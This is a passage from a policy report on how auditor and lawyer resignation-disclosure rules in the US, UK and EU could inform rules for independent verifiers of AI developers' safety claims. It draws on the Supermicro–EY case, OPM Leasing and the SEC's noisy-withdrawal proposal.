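Suppose the board receives this report on a Monday. Under *15 USC 78j1*, the company has one business day to notify the SEC and must give the auditor a copy of the notice, which shows the auditor whether the company has complied. If the auditor has no copy by the end of Tuesday, it may resign or stay on, but either way it must send the SEC its own report by the end of Wednesday.

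Once the auditor concludes that Section 10A's conditions hold, it must therefore inform the SEC even if it resigns. By contrast, an auditor that withdraws under the IAASB's standard may have told only the board. Section 10A also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what it says in the report. Petrel has no comparable protection if it tells an authority something that its contract with Larkfield covers.

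The public doesn't normally see these notices and reports, because the SEC treats them as confidential. The SEC's Rule 10A-1 requires the company's notice to include a description of the illegal act. Under the same rule, a Section 10A report doesn't replace the letter an auditor owes under Item 304, so an auditor that resigns over an illegal act has to provide both. The SEC gets the full allegation, while investors get the company's announcement and the auditor's response to it.

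It is hard to find out how often auditors use Section 10A, but PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities* (2025) summarises an SEC notice that describes such reports as rare. (Despite that title, the notice looks like a routine renewal of a rule already in force.) Reports may be rare because boards usually act once they know that the alternative is a report to the SEC, or because auditors are reluctant to conclude that all three conditions hold. Confidentiality makes it difficult for outsiders to tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

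### Britain: the auditor writes first

In the United Kingdom, an auditor that leaves a "public interest company", meaning a bank, an insurer or a company listed on a regulated market, must always send the company a statement of its reasons. Under the *Companies Act 2006, Part 16* (2006), in the version current to August 2026, a resignation from such a company has no effect until the auditor supplies that statement. A US auditor, by contrast, can resign first and decide later whether to comment.

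The statement then has to reach several different readers:

| Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Send the company a statement of reasons | With the resignation notice |
| Auditor | Send a copy to the audit regulator | At the same time |
| Company | Send copies to everyone entitled to receive its accounts, or apply to a court | 14 days after receiving the statement |
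| Auditor | Send a copy to the public register of companies, if it has not heard of a court application within 21 days | A further 7 days |
| Company | Give the audit regulator its own account of the reasons, or endorse the auditor's | 28 days from the auditor's departure |

Missing one of these deadlines can be a criminal offence, punishable by a fine. Like the American auditor's letter, the company's own account to the regulator allows someone in authority to compare what the two sides say. In Britain, however, shareholders see the auditor's version, while the company's may go only to the regulator.

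A company that dislikes the statement can ask a court to stop its circulation, but the Act allows this only if the court finds that the auditor is using the statement "to secure needless publicity for defamatory matter". Embarrassment and commercial confidentiality aren't enough. If the company wins, it doesn't have to send the statement out, and the court may make the auditor pay some or all of its costs. The company must still tell the people who would have received the statement what the court ordered, so they learn that a statement exists. By then the regulator already has a copy. If the company loses or drops the case, it has 14 days to circulate the statement.

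A resigning auditor can also demand a shareholders' meeting to hear its explanation. The directors have 21 days to call the meeting and must hold it within 28 days of giving notice, so the auditor may wait up to seven weeks. The auditor can have a written statement sent to shareholders beforehand and can speak at the meeting.

The rules are lighter for other companies. The auditor doesn't need to give reasons if it leaves at the normal end of its term. The same is true if its only reasons are on a short list of "exempt reasons", such as the company being wound up, and nothing else about its departure needs attention. Otherwise, the auditor must send a statement. If it declares that nothing in the statement needs the attention of shareholders or creditors, the company doesn't have to circulate the statement, though the regulator still gets a copy.

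Such declarations are a routine part of changing auditor. When HaysMac resigned from the media company Digitalbox in July 2026 after a review of its contract, Digitalbox's *Change of auditor* reported HaysMac's confirmation that there were no circumstances to bring to anyone's attention. MOH Nippon's *Change of Auditor* in October reported that its auditor, MHA, had nothing to raise except that it was leaving after a competitive tender in which the company hadn't reappointed it.

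Announcements that an auditor has nothing to report are dull, but they are better than silence. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006), the previous law, from 1985, required an auditor to make a statement only if it thought there was something relevant to report. If no statement appeared, readers couldn't be sure whether the auditor had no concerns or had neglected to voice them. The 2006 Act required auditors to say so when they had nothing to report. Parliament rewrote the details in 2015 and added the exempt reasons, so auditors of smaller companies can again stay silent in some harmless cases.

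British auditors must give reasons for resigning, but the Act doesn't list them as Item 304 does. In April 2026 Crowe resigned as auditor of Quantum Data Energy, a London-listed company, two business days before its annual reporting deadline. Quantum Data Energy's *Company's Response to Former Auditor Resignation* (2026) disputes Crowe's reasons, which the announcement's summary calls vague. The company said it was seeking clarification and considering its legal options. Its shares were suspended, and a new auditor was trying to finish the work. This is only the company's side, and Crowe may have been clearer than the company admits. But a US company in the same position would have had to state whether each of the four reportable events had occurred, and Crowe could have confirmed or denied the company's statements.

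### The European Union: both sides explain to the regulator

EU rules protect auditors both before and after they leave. Article 38 of *Directive 2006/43/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) allows a company to dismiss its auditor only on proper grounds, which don't include a difference of opinion about accounting or audit procedures. British law has a similar rule when someone asks a court to remove the auditor of a public interest company. But shareholders there can also vote an auditor out at any time, after giving it a chance to respond in writing.

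If an auditor resigns or is dismissed before its term ends, the directive requires both the auditor and the company to inform the national oversight authority and give an adequate explanation. The authority therefore gets two accounts, and neither side controls what the other tells it.

Article 38 sets no deadline for the explanation and doesn't require anyone to publish it. Member states can add such rules in their own laws, but under the directive alone, the authority could know why an auditor resigned without investors finding out.

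In 2022 the EU extended Article 38's existing rules on dismissal and explanation to also cover people who check companies' sustainability reports. These reports deal with environmental and social matters, so the evidence may be very different from financial records. The directive's latest amendment, in February 2026, left Article 38 unchanged. The 2022 extension is probably the most encouraging precedent for AI verifiers, because it shows that a duty to explain a resignation doesn't depend on the claim being about money.

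### What brings the explanation out

If Petrel resigned from its work on Larkfield's model tomorrow, none of these rules would apply. The American, British and European systems differ in who speaks first and who gets to listen, but between them they rely on five features that Petrel would miss:

1. **A duty on the client.** Larkfield would have to announce that Petrel had left.
2. **A right of reply.** If Larkfield announced that Petrel's work had "concluded as planned", Petrel could say publicly that this was false. At present its confidentiality agreement might stop it from correcting even that.
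3. **A fixed list of reasons.** Larkfield would have to say whether Petrel had left with tests unfinished or after finding that a safety claim was wrong. A free-form statement could blur the two, whether by accident or because both sides preferred it that way.
4. **A deadline.** An explanation that arrives six months later is of little use if customers have been relying on the model since its release. For AI the deadline might need to be shorter than an auditor's, since Larkfield could release another model within weeks.
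5. **A regulator who receives it.** Some of Petrel's reasons might be too dangerous to publish, such as details of how a model could help someone build a weapon. Petrel could still give them in full to an official with the power to act, while the public learned only that it had resigned and under which heading.

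## How much a resignation has told outsiders

Listed US companies have been announcing the loss of their auditors for decades, so researchers can test whether outsiders learned anything from the announcements. Most studies look at share prices. They estimate how much a company's share price would have changed without the announcement, given the rest of the market, and subtract that from the actual change to get the *abnormal return*. If it is reliably negative in the days around an announcement, investors treated the announcement as bad news. Investors can be wrong, so other studies track which companies later had to correct their accounts or ran into serious trouble.

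### How share prices reacted

Investors reacted most clearly when the company disclosed a specific warning from the auditor. *Market reactions to disclosure of reportable events* (Whisenant, Sankaraguruswamy and Raghunandan, 2003) studied 1,264 auditor changes from 1993 to 1996. In 118 of them, the company disclosed a reportable event, which is one of the warnings on a list set by the SEC. These companies had an average abnormal return of -2.75 percent over three days and -5.53 percent over seven.

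The result held after Whisenant and colleagues controlled for whether the auditor had resigned and whether it had disagreed with the client, so investors seem to have reacted to the warning itself. They reacted more strongly to warnings about the reliability of the accounts or management's honesty than to warnings about weak internal controls.

A resignation without a stated reason looks like a much weaker signal. *Do auditor resignations reduce uncertainty about the quality of firms’ financial reporting?* (Beneish, Hopkins and colleagues, 2005) examined 109 resignations from 1994 to 1998. In about a quarter, the company disclosed a disagreement over its accounting or the adequacy of its controls, and its shares fell. In the rest, nobody explained the resignation, and it had no measurable effect on the share price. Beneish and colleagues concluded that investors learn nothing from a resignation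 alone.

Two other studies did find a negative market reaction. In Britain, Dunn, Hillier and Marshall (*The market reaction to auditor resignations*, 1999) found that shares fell on the date of the resignation letter, even though very few letters mentioned a problem. They point out that resigning is costly for an audit firm, especially when the client is a quoted company, so investors may take a departure seriously however bland the letter is. In the United States, Shu (*Auditor resignations*, 2000) also found a negative reaction, and its size varied with the risk of litigation. The finding of no effect rests on only about 80 unexplained resignations, which may be too few to reveal a small average fall.

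The measured fall in share price also depends on how long researchers track it. Choi, Mande and Son (2019), in *How do investors react to auditor resignations?*, found that shares started to fall 60 days before the announcement and kept falling for at least 30 days after it, so a study covering only a few days would miss most of the decline. The early start suggests that many investors already know the company is in difficulty when the auditor resigns, and that the resignation only confirms it.

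Dismissals worry investors less than resignations, but a lot depends on whether the company has found a replacement. A company with a new auditor lined up can report both changes in a single filing, while one without a successor has to file twice. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* (2018), a working paper that reviews earlier research, reports what a 2008 study by Lynch found about the two groups. Shares showed no significant reaction to single filings. On the day of the first of two filings, they fell by 2.28 percent on average:

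| How the auditor left, with no successor named | Abnormal return on the day |
|---|---|
| Resigned | -2.86% |
| Declined to stand for reappointment | -2.04% |
| Dismissed by the company | -1.06% |

The shares recovered only slightly when the company named its new auditor. Investors apparently took the delay before the appointment as a sign that the company had not expected to lose its auditor, or that other firms did not want the job.

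### What happened to the companies afterwards

Sudden auditor departures have been a fair guide to later trouble. *Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk* reports that sudden departures were more often resignations than planned ones were, and that in the following year these companies were more likely to have weak internal controls and to lose their stock market listing. In the working paper on double filings, companies whose auditor had resigned and which had no successor ready scored worst on statistical measures of accounting manipulation and bankruptcy risk. Those scores indicate risk but don't prove manipulation.

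An auditor's resignation can also come after the company has published the bad news, too late to warn anyone of it. *Evidence on the association between financial restatements and auditor resignations* found that a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, sharply raises the odds that its auditor will resign. Restatements that involved fraud or turned a profit into a loss seemed to account for much of the effect.

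The explanations in filings about an auditor's departure have been much less useful than the circumstances. Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Sustersic Stevens studied dismissals, which companies may make for good reasons or to get rid of an auditor who is finding errors. The reasons companies gave were useless for predicting restatements, according to University of Notre Dame's *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*. The date was more informative, because a dismissal becomes a warning sign once the second quarter of the company's financial year has ended, as Roddel (2017) explains in *Investors*. After a late dismissal, the risk of accounting errors doubled and the risk of serious control weaknesses quadrupled over the next two years, according to CFO South Africa's *Don't leave auditor dismissal too late*.

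Companies also seem less likely to explain an auditor change when there are signs of trouble. *Voluntary disclosure of reasons for auditor changes and the capital market* found that managers were less likely to give a reason when there had been red flags before the change. *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork* found that companies that changed auditors during their annual audit were more likely than others to announce a restatement and to have the new auditor warn that they might not survive. But it found no sign that these companies had disclosed more adverse events when they announced the change.

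An AI developer that could choose whether to explain a verifier's exit would have the same temptation.

### Ernst & Young leaves Supermicro

Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, makes servers, many of them for AI. In late July 2024 its auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), raised concerns with the board's audit committee about governance, transparency and internal control over financial reporting. The board appointed a new director and set up a special committee, which hired the law firm Cooley and the forensic accountants Secretariat to investigate. The special committee gave EY its interim findings on 2 October.

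EY resigned on 24 October, before it had finished auditing the year to June 2024. It wrote in its resignation letter that it could no longer rely on what management and the audit committee told it, and did not want to be associated with the accounts management had prepared. These reasons closely match the second kind of reportable event on the SEC's list.

Supermicro announced its accounting firm's resignation on 30 October, the last day the SEC's rules allowed. Its shares fell 33 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*. That is about twelve times the average three-day fall that Whisenant and colleagues measured for reportable events.

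Supermicro thought EY had resigned too soon. Its *Form 10-Q*, a quarterly report filed in February 2025, gives two of the company's reasons: much of the audit was incomplete, and the special committee had neither gathered all the relevant information nor reached its final conclusions. The report also states that there were no disagreements or reportable events other than what the October announcement had described. It doesn't specify whether the announcement had described a disagreement or a reportable event.

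On 18 November, 25 days after EY resigned, Supermicro appointed BDO as its new auditor. On 2 December, Supermicro published the special committee's findings. The committee had found nothing to raise substantial concerns about the integrity of senior management or the audit committee, which it considered suitably independent. It found that the "tone at the top" had been appropriate in the rehiring of former employees. It also wrote that the facts did not support EY's resignation or conclusions. The shares rose by more than 30 percent, according to NBC Philadelphia's *Super Micro Computer pops 30%*.

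Outsiders could not check the committee's work because the company published only a summary. One critic, Weber, told CFO Dive that the committee had "whitewashed" the allegations and that the company should release the full findings if it wanted to reassure investors. Weber also questioned the review's independence. Cooley's lawyers had worked more than 9,000 hours and Secretariat about 2,500, and it is accountants who have to meet a professional standard of independence and objectivity.

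Fortune (2025) reported that the investigation had cost $18.6 million by February 2025. Supermicro had also missed the deadlines for its annual report and two quarterly reports, which it blamed on EY, and it needed extra time from Nasdaq to stay listed.

It filed all three on 25 February, the last day of that extension. BDO gave a clean opinion on the accounts for the year to June 2024 but an adverse opinion on the company's internal control over financial reporting. Supermicro (2025) announced that it had not had to restate any earlier accounts. The shares rose about 12 percent the next day, CFO Dive reported. Investors evidently cared more about the sound accounts than the poor controls. The adverse opinion came with full information about what was wrong and what was not, though such an opinion sounds far worse than a resignation.

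### Whether EY's alarm was false

EY's resignation was a false alarm by the usual test, because Supermicro did not later have to correct its accounts. Investors who sold at the bottom because they expected a restatement were wrong, even though Supermicro had fitted the worst profile in the research. Its auditor had resigned, and it took another 19 days after the announcement to appoint a new one.

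But EY had not asserted that the accounts were wrong. One of its concerns in July was internal controls, and BDO agreed on that point. In May 2026, CFO Dive reported that Supermicro had still not fixed the weaknesses in its controls as of 31 March, more than a year after BDO's opinion, which a former auditor called "pretty surprising".

EY resigned because it did not trust what it was being told, and it is harder to judge whether that distrust was justified. The special committee disagreed with EY, but the committee's findings have since become less convincing. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member, with leading a scheme to smuggle $2.5 billion of hardware containing Nvidia chips to China. The committee had reviewed 11 export transactions in 2024 and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls. *Supermicro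 investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that court records suggest the alleged scheme was running at the time. Liaw, whom the company had rehired in 2021, has pleaded not guilty, and the trial is due in March 2027.

None of this proves EY right. Its stated concerns were about governance and financial reporting, and prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself of any wrongdoing. Supermicro (2026) announced in August that a second internal investigation, again led by the company's own directors, had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme or that the scheme had made past accounts unreliable. In 2024 the special committee had recommended that the company replace its chief financial officer "immediately", but Gerut found the same person still in the job 20 months later.

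EY's resignation was therefore a false alarm about the accounts but a valid warning about the controls, and whether its distrust was justified is still unresolved. Similarly, suppose Petrel resigned because it no longer trusted the transcripts Larkfield was supplying, and another verifier later confirmed Larkfield's claim that L-4 had solved only 26 of the 60 tasks. Petrel could still have been right about the transcripts. Readers can judge a warning fairly only if they know which claim it was about.

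### What a departure should do to a reader's estimate

Simple arithmetic with hypothetical numbers shows how much depends on whether outsiders can see the departure.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI models, each has a safety claim from its developer and a publicly known verifier. 100 of the claims are unsound and 900 are sound. Verifiers leave in 50 percent of the cases where the claim is unsound, because they have found a problem, and in 5 percent of the cases where it is sound, because they ran out of time or fell out with the developer. They attest in all other cases.

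| | Unsound claims | Sound claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier leaves | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Verifier attests | 50 | 855 | 905 |

A reader who hears only that a verifier has left knows that the model is one of the 95 in the top row. Of these, 50 have unsound claims, so the departure raises the probability of an unsound claim from 10 percent to about 53 percent. That is a big increase, but the odds are still close to even, because verifiers are ten times as likely to leave an unsound engagement but there are nine times as many sound ones.

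Now suppose that nobody announces engagements and that 60 percent of the models never had a verifier. Assume that sound and unsound claims are equally likely to lack one. The 600 models without a verifier include 60 with unsound claims. Of the 400 with a verifier, 40 have unsound claims and 360 have sound ones. Verifiers resign from 20 of the 40 (half) and 18 of the 360 (5 percent).

| | Unsound claims | Sound claims | Total |
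|---|---|---|---|
| Never had a verifier | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Verifier left without notice | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| No attestation, as the reader sees it | 80 | 558 | 638 |

The reader sees only the total of the first two rows, and so can't tell the 38 models whose verifiers departed from the 600 that nobody had checked. Of these 638 models without an attestation, 80 have unsound claims. That is about 12.5 percent, barely above the 10 percent the reader started with, even though the verifiers behaved exactly as before.

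A reason would help as much as visibility does. Suppose that, in the 95 visible departures, the verifier states that its evidence contradicts the claim in 40 of the 50 unsound cases and, mistakenly, in 5 of the 45 sound ones. Then 40 of the 45 departures with that reason, or 89 percent, involve unsound claims, compared with 10 of the 50 without it, or 20 percent. This fits the finding by Beneish and colleagues that nearly all the information was in the minority of resignations that came with an explanation.

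### Dismissing the auditor first

These calculations assume that people would not change their behavior once readers started treating departures as warnings, but the history of auditing suggests that they would.

A company that expects its auditor to resign can dismiss it first and describe the change as routine. The working paper on double filings quotes an earlier researcher, Scholz, as saying that "some dismissals are implicit resignations". Some indirect evidence comes from Lee's *Auditor Changes and Stock Price Crashes*, which found that before a crash, the Big 4 (the largest audit firms) tended to resign from companies at high risk of one. Companies at high risk were also more likely to dismiss a Big 4 auditor than a smaller one. Both sides seem to have been trying to end the relationship. The late dismissals in Burks and Stevens's study are also what one would expect if some companies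 were dismissing auditors who had begun to find errors.

But a company can justifiably dismiss its auditor for missing an accounting problem. Hennes, Leone and Miller (2014), in *Determinants and Market Consequences of Auditor Dismissals after Accounting Restatements*, studied when boards dismiss auditors after a restatement. A rule that treated every dismissal as a cover-up would discourage boards from replacing bad auditors.

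### Looking for a softer successor

The company may then look for an auditor that will accept what the last one refused. The evidence that this works is mixed. *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* cites a study of small British companies that found some support for this, but also a 2006 study that found earnings management (adjusting the accounts to make profits look better) did not increase on average after a change of auditor.

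Companies that lose their auditor tend to move to smaller audit firms. The study of restatements found this among companies that had made relatively severe corrections, and *Earnings volatility and auditor risk assessments* found it among companies with very volatile earnings after a Big 4 firm had resigned. But a smaller auditor isn't necessarily more lenient, and the company may have had little choice. According to *An Ex Post Examination of Auditor Resignations* (2011), large firms are more selective than small ones about replacing an auditor that has resigned.

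Audit fees suggest that successors know the risks they are taking on. Griffin and Lont (2011), in *Audit fees around dismissals and resignations*, found unusually high fees both before and after a resignation. Fees around dismissals were lower than normal, which they took to mean that both the old and the new auditor were cutting prices to keep the client. If auditors soften under pressure from clients, a cheap new auditor after a dismissal would be more worrying than an expensive one after a resignation. BDO, at least, was not lenient about Supermicro's controls.

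Quietly replacing verifiers would make attestations less reliable as well as making departures less informative. In the first example, suppose that in 25 of the 50 unsound cases where the verifier would have left, developers foresee this and secretly replace it with one that will attest. That leaves 25 visible departures from unsound engagements and 45 from sound ones, so the probability that a departure came from an unsound engagement is 25 in 70, or 36 percent. Attested claims rise from 905 to 930, and the unsound ones among them from 50 to 75, which raises the chance that an attested claim is unsound from 5.5 percent to 8.1 percent. Readers would have no way to notice the change, so they would trust the attestations more than they should.

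### Never hiring a verifier

Listed companies must have an auditor, so research on auditing offers no direct test of what happens when a company can go without one. Supermicro, for example, had to find a new auditor or risk losing its listing. An AI developer that doubts its own claim can choose not to have it checked, or can invite a verifier to check only the parts it is confident about.

Suppose, in the second example, that developers with unsound claims avoid verifiers more often, so that 80 of the 100 unsound claims go unchecked instead of 60, while the total number of unchecked models stays at 600. Verifiers then check 20 unsound claims and withdraw from 10 of them, and they check 380 sound claims and withdraw from 19. Of the 629 models without an attestation, 90 have unsound claims, or about 14 percent. Even when developers deliberately avoid verifiers, a missing attestation tells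 a reader little, because so many developers with sound claims have no verifier either.

### Leaving early for fear of liability

Investors who lose money often sue the auditor, so an auditor has a reason to drop a risky client before anything goes wrong. Shu found that resignations were more likely when a client's legal exposure had increased. They were also more likely when the client had become a poor match for the audit firm, which seemed to happen mainly because the audit firm had changed. Some resignations therefore reflect the auditor's own strategy, and outsiders can learn very little about the accounts from them.

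A departure is weaker evidence of an unsound engagement when verifiers leave sound ones more often. If verifiers in the first example became nervous and left 20 percent of sound engagements instead of 5 percent, there would be 180 departures from sound engagements and still 50 from unsound ones. The probability that a visible departure came from an unsound engagement would then be 50 in 230, or 22 percent, down from 53 percent. Four times as many developers with sound claims would also have to explain why their verifier had left.

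An AI verifier may instead be under pressure to stay with a developer. A large audit firm can lose one client and still have thousands of others, while a verifier of frontier models has only a handful of developers to work with and may need each one's goodwill to get access to its next model. The verifier could easily stay too long, in which case departures would be rare and more alarming, but attestations would be worth less.

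Auditors' caution did seem to give investors useful information about the clients that auditors kept. Beneish and colleagues thought that many unexplained resignations came from periodic reviews in which an audit firm decided which of its riskier clients to keep. When such a firm resigned from one client, the shares of its other poorly performing clients in the same industry rose. Investors seem to have reasoned that the auditor had reviewed those companies too and chosen to stay. They could do this only because they knew who the auditor's other clients were.

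## Noisy withdrawal: the rule proposed for lawyers after Sarbanes-Oxley

When an auditor leaves a listed US company, the company has to announce it and the auditor can respond to the announcement. No such rule covers the company's lawyers. A lawyer who discovers that a client is committing fraud may have to stop working for them without being free to say why. Noisy withdrawal is a compromise between silence and full disclosure, in which the lawyer gives a warning but keeps the facts confidential. In 2002 the SEC proposed making it compulsory.

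### OPM Leasing and the law firm that left quietly

O.P.M. Leasing Services (OPM) leased computers to large companies such as AT&T and General Motors. It borrowed money to buy the machines, then used the leases as security for more loans. *The Client-Fraud Dilemma* (Krach, 1987) tells its story, drawing largely on the report of OPM's bankruptcy trustee. OPM never made money. Its owners, Mordecai Weissman and Myron Goodman, kept it going by using the same computers as security for several loans, and later by forging signatures and falsifying leases. By the time OPM collapsed in early 1981, it had borrowed more than $196 million on fraudulent leases.

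OPM's law firm, Singer Hutner, wrote opinion letters that lenders relied on, and earned over 60 percent of its revenue from OPM. On 12 June 1980, Goodman told the firm that he might have carried out some "wrongful transactions". A letter from OPM's chief in-house accountant, describing the fraud, reached the firm the same day, but Goodman somehow got hold of it before anyone had read it. He refused to return it or explain further unless the firm promised him complete confidentiality. The firm couldn't promise this because it also represented Weissman and OPM. The firm then met the accountant, who said that OPM had committed a multi-million-dollar fraud, that the firm had unknowingly helped by basing opinion letters on false documents, and that OPM probably couldn't survive without more fraud.

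Singer Hutner hired two outside experts, a law school dean and a lawyer who had taught legal ethics. They advised that the firm could continue to represent OPM if Goodman assured it that the wrongdoing had stopped. They also thought the firm had neither a duty nor a right to disclose the fraud in the old leases, because it was over. As a precaution, OPM would certify in writing that each new deal was genuine. But after June OPM obtained another $70 million in loans on fraudulent leases. In September the firm voted to withdraw.

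It told anyone who asked that both sides had agreed to part. One of the experts advised a partner not to warn even a close friend about OPM. A second law firm took over without knowing about the fraud, and OPM borrowed more than $15 million on further fraudulent leases before it filed for bankruptcy in March 1981.

According to the notes in the SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2002), both the new firm and OPM's new chief legal officer asked why Singer Hutner had left. OPM replied that it had agreed not to discuss the reasons. It then led them to believe that this silence protected Singer Hutner, which had supposedly charged too much and been too small to handle the work. Singer Hutner had left OPM free to make up its own explanation.

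Goodman and Weissman pleaded guilty to charges related to the fraud, and Singer Hutner became a defendant in a series of lawsuits. The trustee called the experts' guidance "the worst possible advice" for everyone concerned, including OPM. One of the experts replied that the advice had been correct given what they knew at the time. Krach wonders which had failed the other, Singer Hutner or the legal profession.

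### The bar's compromise

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main professional body for US lawyers, writes model ethics rules that each state can adopt, change or ignore. Its 1969 rules required lawyers to disclose a fraud if the client had used their services to commit it. According to Koniak, Cramton and Cohen (2002), three law professors who wrote to the SEC in support of its proposal, the ABA abandoned this duty by adding an exception for "privileged" information in 1974 and then interpreting it to cover everything confidential. They attribute the change to an SEC lawsuit that tried to hold lawyers to the original duty. Only 14 of the more than 40 states that had adopted the 1969 version followed the ABA.

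In the early 1980s an ABA commission proposed letting lawyers reveal confidences to prevent a client from causing serious financial harm by crime or fraud, or to repair the damage from a fraud that had used their services. The ABA's House of Delegates rejected both ideas in 1983, but many members disliked the absolute ban that remained. The article *Rule 1.6 and the Noisy Withdrawal* describes the compromise the delegates reached that August. They added a comment to the confidentiality rule, stating that the rule didn't prevent a lawyer from giving notice of withdrawal or from disaffirming an opinion or document. Lawyers came to call this the "noisy withdrawal" loophole.

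The ABA's ethics committee explained the loophole in 1992, in Formal Opinion 92-366. According to Koniak and colleagues, the committee based the opinion on the lawyer's duty not to assist a client's crime or fraud. If a client is still using a lawyer's letter to deceive people, the lawyer may have to disown the letter to avoid assisting the fraud. The SEC points out that the committee allowed a lawyer to disown earlier work only if the client's fraud was continuing or intended.

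Under that limit in Opinion 92-366, the experts in the OPM case would presumably have advised against a noisy withdrawal too, because in June 1980 they treated the fraud as finished. The firm could have disowned its letters only if it concluded that the fraud was continuing, and Goodman was assuring the firm that the fraud had ended.

New York's ethics code had a more practical test. New York Legal Ethics' *‘Noisy Withdrawal’ from Client’s Fraud* explains that a lawyer who discovered that an opinion rested on materially inaccurate information could withdraw it if they believed someone was still relying on it. Under that test, Singer Hutner could have withdrawn its letters without knowing what Goodman was planning, because the letters were based on false documents and lenders were still relying on them.

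### The SEC's proposal, step by step

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 307 required the SEC to set minimum standards within 180 days for lawyers who represent companies before it. The standards had to include a duty to report up, first to the company's senior officers and then to its board. The SEC's proposal, published in November, added compulsory noisy withdrawal for cases in which reporting up failed.

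Suppose an outside lawyer is helping a listed company prepare its annual report and finds signs that some of its customers don't exist. Under the SEC's proposal, the lawyer would have taken these steps:

1. The lawyer decides whether the information would lead a reasonable lawyer to believe that a material violation has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur. Violations include breaches of securities law and of directors' and officers' duties to the company. The lawyer doesn't have to investigate, but can't ignore the evidence.
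2. The lawyer reports the evidence to the chief legal officer, or to that officer and the chief executive together, and keeps a record. The chief legal officer must look into it and tell the lawyer the outcome.
3. If the lawyer gets no appropriate response within a reasonable time, the report goes to the audit committee. A company without one must have another committee of independent directors or the full board hear it. The lawyer can go straight to the directors if telling the executives would be futile, for example because they seem to be involved.
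4. If the directors don't respond appropriately either, the lawyer explains to them why their response is inadequate and documents it.
5. The lawyer then considers whether the violation is continuing or about to happen, and whether it is likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors. If so, the lawyer must immediately stop all work for the company, citing "professional considerations".
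6. Within one business day of withdrawing, the lawyer notifies the SEC in writing and gives the same reason.
7. The lawyer promptly disaffirms anything in the company's filings that they helped to prepare and reasonably believe is, or may be, materially false or misleading. Here that could include the sales figures.

The company can prevent this by correcting the figures or by showing the lawyer a reputable law firm's opinion that addresses the lawyer's concerns. Merely assuring the lawyer that there is nothing to worry about wouldn't count.

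A noisy withdrawal is harder to trigger than a report to the board because step 5 requires substantial injury. The SEC used the OPM fraud as an example. The fraud began to emerge when an attorney noticed that a customer's lease payments were going to OPM instead of the lender, and an investigation found two leases without proper documents. The SEC thought that two forged leases were clearly material, but arguably unlikely to cause substantial injury to OPM by themselves. A lawyer who knew only about those two would have had to report up, but not to make a noisy withdrawal.

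The phrase "professional considerations" was meant to show that the lawyer hadn't left over fees or legal strategy, while keeping the facts confidential. The SEC also wrote into the proposal that sending the notice would not breach attorney-client privilege, which protects communications between lawyers and their clients.

### In-house lawyers, past violations and dismissals

The proposed rule would not have required in-house lawyers to resign, because the SEC thought it "unreasonably harsh" to make someone give up their job. Instead, they would have had one business day to tell the SEC that they intended to disaffirm part of a filing, and would then have had to do so promptly. In-house lawyers who hadn't worked on a tainted filing would not have had to tell the SEC anything.

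If the violation was over, all these steps became optional for both kinds of lawyer. The SEC reasoned that silence doesn't help a violation that has already ended. But it counted a false statement in a filing as a continuing violation while it remained uncorrected and investors might rely on it. Many accounting frauds would therefore have fallen under the compulsory rule even if the company had stopped inventing sales.

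The SEC also tried to stop companies from avoiding the rule by changing lawyers. The chief legal officer would have had to tell any replacement that the previous lawyer had left for professional considerations. A lawyer who believed that the company had fired them for reporting up could have told the SEC so and disaffirmed tainted filings. The SEC added this after a case in Florida, where a company fired a lawyer who had raised concerns about inflated profits. In August 2002 the governors of the state bar voted 22 to 15 that the lawyer couldn't report those concerns to the SEC.

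A company could have relieved its lawyers of the duty to make a noisy withdrawal by setting up a special committee of independent directors, including at least one from the audit committee. A lawyer who reported a violation to this committee would have met their duty under the rule. If the company then ignored the committee's instructions, each committee member, the chief executive and the chief legal officer would have been individually responsible for notifying the SEC. Koniak and colleagues expected many or most companies to choose this option, so lawyers might seldom have had to make a noisy withdrawal.

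The SEC expected noisy withdrawals to be rare because directors would act to avoid them. For its paperwork estimates, it assumed about ten notices a year from some 18,200 companies. That was a guess, but a plausible one, because auditors had sent the SEC fewer than a dozen reports in four years under the law on illegal acts.

### What the SEC adopted, and the alternative it offered

In January 2003 the SEC adopted the duty to report up in its Part 205 rules, but left out compulsory noisy withdrawal. The SEC explained in *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003) that the vast majority of commenters had asked for more time. Section 307 set a deadline only for reporting up, so the SEC could postpone the noisy withdrawal requirement.

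Under Part 205, the lawyer's duty ends once they have reported to the board and, if its response is inadequate, explained why. Part 205 also permits reporting out. Simon (2003), in *Proposed SEC Standards*, lists three purposes for which a lawyer may give the SEC confidential information without the company's consent:

- to prevent a material violation that is likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors;
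- to prevent perjury or a fraud on the SEC in an investigation or administrative proceeding;
- to repair the damage from a material violation that used the lawyer's services and has caused, or may cause, such an injury.

The SEC had proposed a similar permission in November alongside the compulsory notice. A lawyer who uses the permission can reveal far more than a noisy withdrawal would, but using it is optional. Because a lawyer who stays silent could know of a serious fraud, the SEC can infer less from silence than it could if notice were compulsory, when silence would be some evidence that the lawyer was satisfied with the client's response.

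The SEC also asked for comments on an alternative in which the company, instead of the lawyer, would disclose the withdrawal. That alternative is much closer to the rules for auditors.

| | Original proposal, November 2002 | Part 205, adopted January 2003 | Alternative proposal, January 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | The lawyer | The lawyer, if they choose to | The company; if it fails to, the lawyer may |
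| To whom | The SEC | The SEC | The SEC and the public |
| What triggers it | The lawyer reasonably believes that a continuing or imminent violation is likely to cause substantial injury | The lawyer reasonably believes that disclosure is necessary for one of the three purposes | The lawyer reasonably concludes that there is substantial evidence of such a violation |
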